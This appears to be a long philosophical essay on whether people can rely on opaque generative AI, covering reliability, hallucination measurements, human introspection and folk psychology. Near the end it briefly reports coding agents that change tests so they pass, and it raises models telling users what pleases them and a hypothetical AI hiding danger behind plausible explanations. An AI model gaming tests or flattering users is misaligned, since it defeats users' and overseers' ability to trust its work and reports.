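Rathkopf agrees that such errors are untraceable, but thinks it can be enough to know *when* a model fails and understand the subject well enough to catch the failures. His main example is AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2. It generates possible structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and it sometimes produces a neat, compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers reduced the problem through training but couldn't eliminate it.

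But they could work around it, because biologists know that these disordered stretches tend to be loose and exposed to the surrounding fluid. The system generates many candidate structures and ranks them, favouring those with more exposed surface and marking down those in which chains of atoms overlap. A separate part of the network, which the developers trained to predict errors, gives each region a confidence score. The developers then tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and confirmed that low scores picked out disordered regions.

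Researchers are therefore relying on the whole procedure, which Rathkopf calls the *workflow*, and it can be more reliable than the model inside it. A workflow doesn't always have to catch individual errors. SEEDS, a weather system, turns a few conventional forecasts into an ensemble of typically 512 maps of how the weather might turn out. Some maps may show physically impossible weather, and there are too many kinds of impossibility to test for each one. But bad maps make little difference to the overall forecast as long as they aren't too common and don't all err in the same direction.

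This answers Alvarado convincingly where it applies, but Rathkopf says that is only where people already have mature knowledge of the subject. The task probably has to be fairly narrow too, so that the same checks work every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease and then about a rash has no equivalent of the rule that disordered proteins are loose. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes the failures of generative systems as uneven and dependent on context, so professionals may not know when a system has moved from competence to failure. Understanding how the system works would be most useful in this situation, but this is also where people understand it least.

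### Reliable but unsafe

All this makes opacity a limit on how far a record extends. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues for a stronger conclusion. He grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it is accurate with a high degree of probability, and still holds that nobody should simply rely on it. (He also argues separately that it isn't the kind of thing one can trust as one trusts a person.)

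His argument depends on a technical notion of safety, which has nothing to do with "AI safety". An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. A *safe belief* is one that somebody formed in a way that could not easily have led to a false belief. The argument runs:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome one is relying on is safe.
2. Knowledge also requires safety.
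3. What generative AI produces is usually true but could easily have been false.
4. So it isn't appropriate to rely on generative AI alone, and doing so doesn't lead to knowledge.

For the first step, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but no sensible person would trust it. He says real skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily end up without an open parachute.

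For the second step he uses a lottery ticket, as Zakharova does. The odds alone don't let its owner *know* that it has lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. She can know by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard adds that anyone would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket because of the odds.

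The third step relies on the fact that generative models sometimes invent information, including sources that don't exist. Pritchard follows Johan Fredrikzon in attributing this to "epistemic indifference". An expert who makes a mistake was trying to be right, and a liar was trying to mislead. A model, on this account, does neither, and instead produces something that resembles an expert's answer. That answer is usually true, but the process that produces it isn't directed at truth.

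The parachute example is less persuasive than it looks, because a 1% chance of falling to one's death is unacceptable whatever causes it. If the flawed parachute failed only once in ten million jumps, its near-failures would still be alarming, since they suggest that a heavier jumper or a damp day might make it fail. But this is again a worry about untested kinds of case. If someone could show that the failure rate held for all the jumps people would actually make, it is hard to see what danger the near-failures would add.

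The lottery example supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim about reliance. The ticket holder doesn't know that she will lose, but she would be foolish to spend the prize money in advance. She can reasonably act on what is very likely, like the doctor who gives paracetamol without knowing that it will work this time. She should still keep the ticket, because keeping it costs her nothing.

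Indifference to truth doesn't show that a source is unsafe either. Safety depends on how firmly a source's outputs are tied to the facts. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but its readings are safe because the liquid inside expands as it gets warmer.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, offer a version of the indifference claim that does concern this tie. They argue that nothing inside the process separates true continuations from false ones, since the software draws both from the same probabilities over possible next tokens. Even so, training may have put nearly all the probability on "Canberra" and almost none on "Sydney". Pritchard could reply that even a small chance of "Sydney" makes every answer a matter of luck, as in a lottery. But software can also take the most probable token every time. Nothing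 is then drawn at random, and a false answer would require a different question or a different model.

### What counts as the same method?

Whether a belief could easily have been false depends on what counts as forming it in the same way. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source of information. On that approach, someone who asks a model for the capital of Australia uses the same method as someone who asks it for precedents on an obscure point of shipping law. If the model invents the precedents, that counts against the first person's belief that the capital is Canberra. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn anything from books, because many books are wrong.

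Reliabilists have long faced a version of this difficulty, the generality problem. One can describe the process behind a belief as asking a computer, asking this model, or asking this model about capital cities, and the error rate may depend on which description one uses.

A fairly narrow description seems right here. If the model answers "Canberra" however the user phrases the question, she could not easily have come to believe that the capital was Sydney, and how the model handles shipping law is irrelevant. But the description can be too narrow. "Asking this model this exact question on this occasion" has an error rate of either 0% or 100%, so every true answer would count as safe.

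A natural place to stop is the group of questions the model handles in the same way, but the user can't see where that group ends. Two questions about capitals may look alike to her even though the model answers one from something like a stored fact and the other from a superficial resemblance. Finding the boundary takes knowledge of the workings or a lot of testing, so Pritchard's argument raises the manager's problem again.

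### How often do current models make things up?

Pritchard's third step is partly an empirical claim, and some measurements bear on it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a software agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. The original test had 6,000 questions in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The main score adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

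The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean the model is wrong on half of all questions.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The company has since changed the questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

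Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, gave the most correct answers (68%), but it was also wrong more often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Its net score of 46 (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon had a net score of 54, and 11% of its responses that weren't correct were wrong, while the rest were partial or missing. Together, these figures imply that about 59% of its answers were correct and a little under 5% were wrong. Leaving out partial and missing answers, Fable 5.1 was wrong about a quarter of the time and Carbon about one time in fourteen.

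These questions are difficult, so we can learn little from the figures about how often the models get easy ones wrong. Results also depend on the subject. In the original test, Artificial Analysis found that models from three different laboratories led across the six areas, and it advised people to choose a model for the task at hand. The suite that includes this test is primarily in English, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so someone who asks questions in Bengali can't assume that the results apply.

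The results partly support Pritchard. Even the most cautious models make things up, and a user who asks Fable 5.1 about an obscure fact could easily get a false answer. But Carbon's results are hard to reconcile with indifference to truth. It was right on about 93% of the questions to which it gave a definite answer, whereas no model got more than 68% of the whole set right. If Carbon had declined questions at random, its answers would have been no more accurate than its knowledge in general. So it almost certainly declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Something in its workings is sensitive to how likely it is to be right, whether or not that counts as a concern for truth.

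Pritchard gives two further examples that he takes to reveal mimicry. One is that a model that has described a picture correctly can get it wrong after a few pixels are changed, even if no human would notice the change. His only source is a 2019 paper by Su and colleagues, who fooled image classifiers by altering a single pixel. Those networks sorted pictures into categories and didn't generate descriptions. Better evidence came in 2023, when Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein used imperceptible changes to control the captions produced by OpenFlamingo, an open model. Neither result shows how a leading model of 2026 would do. Attackers also have to search for such changes, so the examples show that a belief based on a model's description is unsafe when someone may have tampered with the picture, but they show much less about ordinary photographs.

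The other example is that a model usually retracts a false statement as soon as the user challenges it, as though it had never been committed to the statement's truth. Pritchard cites no evidence for this. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that the assistants of the time often withdrew even correct answers when a user questioned them. A tendency to give way under pressure would explain both kinds of retraction, and it isn't evidence of how the model arrived at the original answer. Fresh tests would be needed to find out how readily current models back down.

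### Checking the sources

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI. If a user checks a model's answer for errors and has independent support for it, her belief can be safe, as when a tenant reads the statute that the answer cites.

Many systems now attach sources to their answers, and software can check whether the sources support them. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such a check tests whether an answer agrees with the sources, not whether it is true. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital from memory, but the documents it was supposed to use don't mention the capital, the answer fails. If the documents are wrong, a false answer that agrees with them passes. The check is only as reliable as the documents, but reading lottery results in a newspaper is likewise only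 as reliable as the newspaper, and Pritchard counts that as a way to gain knowledge.

An imperfect check can still make a large difference. If 50 answers in 1,000 are false and the check catches 95% of them, two or three false answers get through. But this works only if the check doesn't tend to fail on the same answers as the system it is checking. When one model checks another and both have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the second may approve the errors it was supposed to catch. A tester can measure this by giving the checker a set of the first model's known errors, though the result covers only the kinds of error she has already found.

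## Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

A manager can't look inside her colleague's head, but she can ask him why he gave a particular answer, and he will tell her. If people can usually say what led them to a conclusion, their decisions are less opaque than a model's in a way that matters for reliance. Those who argue that humans are as opaque as AI systems think people can do this far less often than we suppose.

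### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. They focus mainly on decisions about individuals, such as parole, loans and insurance. Their targets include a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed deploying any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. It also thought regulators should be able to insist on more transparent systems in some fields, even if those systems were less accurate.

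People rarely expect judges or loan officers to reveal exactly how they reached a decision. A loan officer may decide largely on how much she likes the applicant in the first few seconds. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Judges do give reasons, but a judge who has already settled on the fair outcome may search the precedents for something to justify it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that giving reasons isn't the same as revealing the mental processes behind a decision.

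Human opacity doesn't trouble Zerilli and colleagues, because reasons are usually what people need. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. Those reasons explain why she didn't come out, and a description of her neurons wouldn't help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished *intentional* explanations, which cite beliefs and desires, from *design* explanations, which describe how the parts of a system work together. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people affected by an algorithm need only something like an intentional explanation. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that her night trips counted against her, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

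One argument for holding software to a stricter standard is that a person who decides badly can lose her job or go to prison, while a program can't. Zerilli and colleagues reply that we need such penalties because people have motives that lead them astray, and that software has no such motives. They also deny that a program deserves more scrutiny because it may judge millions of people. A supreme court's rulings bind a whole country too, they argue, and high stakes call for more transparency from any decision-maker, human or not. They would probably accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then hold it to what it can achieve.

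### What people know about their own decisions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport what caused their choices. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Position also affected choices in a similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

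In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for instance, made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, cues like this raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably influenced them. But for some cues nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

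Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier had found to be useless, and all of them said it had helped.

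People who only read a description of such experiments made much the same mistakes as the people who took part. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that participants were applying general ideas about what usually influences people, rather than remembering how they had decided. An outsider can apply those ideas just as well. If that is right, the manager may learn little from the colleague's explanation of his answer that she couldn't have guessed.

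These studies don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A person's reason can also be correct even if something else influenced the group. If a cue raises the share of people who give a word from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation.

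They relied partly on a 1970 experiment in which Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo and told them it would make them alert and restless. The insomniacs reported falling asleep 28% faster, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. They insisted that they hadn't thought about the pill. When Kellogg and Baron repeated the experiment in 1975, they found the opposite effect. If the original result was a fluke, the insomniacs may have been right that they hadn't thought about the pill.

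Critics also objected that the 1977 paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softest may be reporting accurately how it felt. She doesn't know that its position made it feel softer, but she never claimed to know what caused her impression.

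### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that although this work was famous, no research programme had continued it. They had already devised a method that avoids some of its problems. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

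Participants noticed the switch immediately on only about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even including cases where they said later that they had suspected something. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any, so that couldn't have been why he chose her. Independent raters found such explanations about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

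This means that a sincere and detailed explanation can be false without the speaker or the listener noticing. When the colleague explains his answer, his confidence is therefore poor evidence that he has identified what produced it. But this doesn't mean that the explanations of real choices were also invented. The decision was also quick and unimportant, and people have little reason to expect a card trick.

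### Why people seem easier to understand

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) proposes that people feel they understand another person's decision better than an algorithm's because they imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume the other person does it the same way.

In each of three online experiments, about 400 people read about a person or an algorithm that judged a prisoner's risk of reoffending, assessed job applicants' video interviews, or diagnosed osteoarthritis from scans. They then rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them had to explain the process in detail first. Trying to explain something tends to expose how little people know about it, so lower ratings in this group suggest that people normally overestimate their understanding.

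| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Recruiting algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Explaining lowered the ratings of both people and algorithms, but people's ratings fell much more. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the radiologist's from 1.52 to 0.33.

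A further experiment tested whether projection was responsible. The researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people find it very hard. Once participants had to explain the judge's method, their understanding of the judge fell by 1.38 points if they had heard that the task was easy, but by only 0.48 if they had heard that it was hard. The message made no significant difference to the drop for the algorithm, as one would expect if people were projecting their own supposed abilities only onto the judge. In another experiment, having some participants first write about how they differed from a radiologist cut the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

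All these figures measure how well people *feel* they understand, and nobody measured how well they could predict what a judge or an algorithm would decide. Part of the difference also remained after the explanation task, when people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. And projection isn't always a mistake. A person who imagines how she would assess a prisoner may come closer to a judge's reasoning than to an algorithm's, because she and the judge are both human.

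Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate but inscrutable algorithms than from less accurate people. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which needs clear evidence in fields such as hiring and healthcare. Where that evidence exists, it is a reason to prefer the algorithm, whether or not people are equally opaque.

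### When only the design will explain a failure

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for two kinds of case, one of which is malfunction. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. To know what to fix, an engineer needs to know that the design allowed a single faulty sensor to cause a disaster. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it wouldn't tell her that.

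We sometimes explain human behavior by a malfunction, as when a neurological disorder, rather than a wish to insult anyone, makes someone shout obscenities. But neuroscience can't usually provide such explanations for human decisions, whereas engineers can often inspect software and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what our algorithms do than for what other people decide, and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default. They allow that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can override this default.

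This is a good reason to inspect a system wherever inspection is feasible, but a weaker reason to withhold reliance on a generative model. Investigators could trace the Boeing failure because engineers had designed the control system and knew what each sensor was for. Developers can't trace a language model's wrong answer about a lease this way. The argument therefore supports a higher standard most clearly where the opacity is shallow.

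Their other case is a system that has no intentional explanation even when it is working properly. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that represent the colours of pixels. One of the features that decides its answer might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

A network that recognizes dogs in pictures may be very accurate, but nobody knows how to translate how it does this into a belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. Someone might discover that the answer for one picture would change if the second pixel were blue, but that might not hold for the next picture, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do. Other software can approximate the network in simpler terms, but nobody can check whether the approximation captures a feature they can't interpret. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a *proper* black box, and argue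 that we must demand a design explanation because no other kind is available.

Much of human perception is like this too. A woman who recognises a dog across a park may mention its ears, but she does not know what her visual system computed and would not understand a formula for it. Unlike the network, though, she has a belief that helps us predict other things she will do. If she thinks there is a dog nearby, she may expect barking and keep hold of her sandwich. It is an empirical question whether the beliefs that users ascribe to a language model predict its behaviour equally well.

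### Equally transparent, differently opaque

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the parity reply's assumption that a degree of transparency good enough for people must also be good enough for AI. He doesn't dispute that AI can be as transparent as people. Hill argues that we can accept limited transparency in people because their hidden thought processes are fairly stable, much the same from one person to the next, and safe, in the sense that they won't lead to the destruction of humanity. Those processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

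Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it has found a strange way to fulfil its instructions. It might offer plausible explanations throughout, which would only help disguise the danger. A more everyday example is that an AI system may develop new forms of racism that nobody knows to look for, whereas people will continue to be racist in predictable ways. The fact that human prejudice is also opaque does not answer this worry.

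The difference Hill describes matters for reliance. When the manager hires a new colleague, she already knows a lot about how he is likely to go wrong, because she has known other people. She learns less about one model by testing another, and perhaps not much about an updated model by testing the earlier version. But models are more uniform than people in one respect. Every copy of a model with the same weights performs the same computations, so a test of one copy is informative about all of them, whereas one lawyer's exam result is little evidence about other lawyers.

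People can also learn whether a system is stable and safe by observing it. Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between opaque AI and humans if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as we are. So the objection is to opaque systems that are also unfamiliar, and people can become more familiar with a system without tracing its computations.

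### Reasons that people live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that stating a reason can help to make it true. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when something else put her off. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid that, she has to start treating experience as she said she did. Her explanation therefore becomes a better guide to how she will treat the next applicant, even though it was wrong about the first.

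Follow-up studies of choice blindness support this. When people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen saw the same pair again, they tended to choose the face they had defended. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own and defended it. A week later their attitudes were still shifted toward the false rating, especially if they had given reasons for it.

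Peters contrasts this with LIME, a program that explains another model's outputs. LIME changes the inputs to an opaque model, observes how the outputs change, and fits a simple model to the results to list the most important factors. LIME has no effect on the opaque model itself. Suppose the opaque model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but LIME lists age as the reason because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a judge who wrongly cited age might begin to take age into account.

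Peters adds that an expert's hunches often begin as explicit reasoning. A doctor learns rules during her training, applies them until they become automatic, and may forget the reasons for them. Her judgement is then opaque even to her, but it still has a rational basis. Peters admits that prejudices can become automatic in the same way, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. Peters knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

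If people do regulate themselves like this, the manager has a reason to value her colleague's explanations, since she wants to know how he will answer the next question. Their self-regulation doesn't help the rejected applicant, who still got a false reason. The effect may also be weaker than Peters suggests. Part of the evidence is that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, but inconsistency can be hard to see in a single decision, even when the decision-maker is asked to explain it. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names.

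The contrast also fits LIME better than it fits a chatbot. When a language model gives a reason, the reason becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next answers, so it can influence them. That influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the software stores the text, and no colleague will bring the reason up with the model later. The influence also doesn't show that the reason was accurate.

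### What parity proves

The evidence about people supports the parity reply's original point, that opacity alone isn't enough reason to withhold reliance. But we could also respond to that evidence by demanding more of people. For example, an employer could make interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers before discussing them. Such demands have limits because, as Günther and Kasirzadeh note, people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

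Knowing why an answer is correct is often more useful than knowing how someone arrived at it. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it. He couldn't explain where the idea came from, but other mathematicians could check the proof. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct serves fairness and trust better than transparency does. For example, a tenant who can read the relevant statute can see why the advice she received is correct, whether a person or a model pointed her to the statute.

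Parity doesn't show that people and models fail in the same circumstances. Suppose most of the colleague's 20 mistakes were in long contracts that he read late in the day, while the model's were scattered among questions that look just like the ones it got right. The manager knows what tiredness does to people, so she can guess when her colleague will go wrong again. She has no similar way to predict the model's next mistake. But it could equally be the model that fails predictably, say only on foreign law, and the colleague who doesn't. She would have to examine the mistakes to find out.

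## Does our everyday understanding of people carry over to AI?

The manager can guess when her colleague is likely to make mistakes because she knows how tiredness affects people. She also knows that he wants a promotion and that he thinks Friday's meeting is in the usual room. She can use this knowledge, without any neuroscience, to predict what he will do in situations she has never seen him in, so it is more than a list of his past behaviour. For example, if the meeting moves across town, she can expect him to leave the office early if he reads the email about it and to go to the usual room if he doesn't.

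In folk psychology, we make predictions like these by ascribing beliefs and aims together, since neither is enough alone. Two people may both believe it is raining, but one stays indoors while the other, who has been hoping for rain all month, goes out to look at her vegetables.

A defender of the argument from opacity holds that we understand people through folk psychology and have nothing comparable for a language model. Whether that is right depends partly on how folk psychology works, which philosophers disagree about.

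### Three accounts of folk psychology

One view is that people apply a theory of mind they have never put into words, much as they follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. Its central rule is roughly that people do what they believe will get them what they want, unless something stops them or they want something else more. Children seem to acquire the theory in stages. In a well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds expect Sally to look for it in the box, where it is, but by about five, most children expect her to look in the basket, where she thinks it is.

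If this view is right, folk psychology carries over to a language model to the extent that its generalisations are true of the model. Some may be. For example, an assistant that "wants" to book a flight and "believes" that one website is down may well try another. But people have also learned, from dealing with other people, that anyone who describes a document in detail has probably read it, and that anyone who can explain contract law can count the letters in a word. These generalisations may be false of models. Users could revise the theory, though, keeping the generalisations that work and dropping the rest.

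In the 1980s, Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman (the same Goldman who defended reliabilism) argued instead that people predict others by *simulation*, which means imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would think or do. Goldman's favourite evidence came from a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late for separate flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second man. They could easily have reached this answer by imagining themselves missing a flight, and it is hard to believe that they all had a theory about missed flights.

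Simulation theory gives the least support for extending folk psychology to AI, because simulation works only if the two minds are alike in the relevant way. A user who imagines how she would answer a question is relying on a mental process that the model doesn't share. She may still predict the answer fairly well, because the model learned from what people wrote, so what she would write is a reasonable guess at what it will produce. Her predictions should be worst where the usual human words occur without the usual human process behind them.

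The third account is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best achieve those aims if those beliefs were true. A person playing against a chess computer can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing, even if she knows nothing about its program. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, although its code contained no such rule.

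On Dennett's account, people are justified in ascribing beliefs and aims to a language model if doing so gives good predictions, even though the model is built unlike us. They can find out whether it does by trying. This approach assumes that the system behaves more or less rationally. When an ordinary program doesn't, people can still predict what it will do from its design, provided that it works as intended. Dennett reserves predictions from a system's physical make-up mainly for breakdowns. Neither alternative helps much with a language model, because nobody designed the procedures that produce its answers and no human could follow every calculation.

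### How we know that other people have minds

Nobody can observe another person's mind directly, so philosophers have long asked what justifies our belief that other people have minds. In 1865, John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people probably have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave as he does, and he knew that his own feelings caused his behaviour. A more recent argument, an inference to the best explanation, is that other people's minds explain what they do and say better than any rival hypothesis, such as that I am imagining them.

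Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, accept that both arguments for consciousness may work for humans and some animals, but argue that they fail for AI systems. An AI system has nothing much like a body, since its hardware may be spread across many machines, several copies can run at once, and nobody has any reason to associate consciousness with any of the parts. A model's conversation resembles ours, but the resemblance is evidence of consciousness only if the cause is plausibly the same. If Mill had discovered that a hidden puppeteer was moving someone's limbs, the movements would have stopped being evidence of feelings. Developers train language models on human text to produce humanlike text, and Babic and Wilson think that knowing this undermines the analogy in the same way. They also argue that models are too opaque for anyone to rescue the analogy by showing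 that a model's internal organisation resembles a brain's.

Babic and Wilson think the inference to the best explanation is no stronger. We can explain a model's talk about its feelings well without supposing it has any, because it is a statistical model fitted to an enormous amount of human writing. We are inclined to take the talk seriously because people readily see minds in things that talk. There is no comparably simple rival explanation of why other humans talk about their feelings. Babic and Wilson conclude that we are in no position to tell whether AI systems are conscious.

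Mill had to start from his own case because feelings are hidden from everyone except the person who has them, but beliefs may not be hidden in that way. On Dennett's account, if attributing beliefs and aims to a system predicts what it does across a wide range of situations, there is nothing further to discover about whether it has them. So someone can doubt that a model feels anything and still have good reason to say that it believes the meeting is on Tuesday.

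Reliance requires even less. The manager can rely on an adviser that isn't conscious, just as she relies on a thermometer. A model's answers are imitations, and imitated grief may involve no grief, but this doesn't matter for her purposes because a correct answer about a lease is still correct when it is imitated.

Our everyday understanding of people can mislead us when we infer something beyond an AI model's answer, such as how the model reached it. If a colleague says that he compared a lease with the statute, we conclude that he did, because people usually say this after doing it. A model can produce the same words because people often write them in that context, even if it never made the comparison.

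### Do language models have beliefs?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether models are disposed to act in the steady, goal-directed way that beliefs and desires require.

They answer yes to the first part. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to count as a representation, such as carrying information about the world and affecting what the system does. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces off its internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7% per square, although its training data never described a board.

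Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second part open. A map represents the world but has no beliefs, because it doesn't use the information it contains. For the philosophers they call interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, beliefs and desires are whatever best explains a system's behaviour, so a system whose behaviour is too disorganised has neither.

The case for applying our everyday understanding of people to AI is strongest for coding agents. Suppose a user asks one to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. While reading the code, the agent finds an out-of-date comment saying that the payment service ignores repeated requests. If the user says that the agent now *believes* this and *wants* to stop the double charges, she can predict that it will look for the fault somewhere else, but return to the payment code if a test contradicts the comment.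 Knowing that the agent is also predicting the next token doesn't help her predict which file it will open.

To predict what an AI agent will do from its aims, a user has to attribute the right aim to it. Coding agents, for example, have sometimes changed a test so that it passes instead of fixing the bug in the program. A user who thinks her agent wants to pass the tests will expect this sooner than one who thinks it wants to fix the bug.

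Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for hesitating even here. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions. It normally starts each session without memories of earlier ones, though some products now save notes. Its behaviour also depends on several influences, including its original training, its later training and the wording of the prompt, and these may not produce a coherent set of desires.

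They consider instability the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to say that the model had a settled view. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry that another wrote on Monday. The other is that the model has a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

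Either reply might save the claim that models have beliefs, but neither would reassure the manager much. If every conversation creates a new agent, she learns less about today's agent from her experience with yesterday's. If the model says whatever will please her, she can't use its answers as a guide to its beliefs, however stable those beliefs are.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than Goldstein and Levinstein and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France, and think sceptics need a good reason to reject them. They argue that occasional failures aren't enough, because small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that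 they have no thoughts.

A sceptic will object that whether ChatGPT understands the question is what is in dispute. But even if Cappelen and Dever are right, a model could have a complete mind and we could still be bad at predicting it. They also hold that a model's mind may be very alien, possibly with kinds of thought that humans can't have, and most of what we know about minds comes from human ones.

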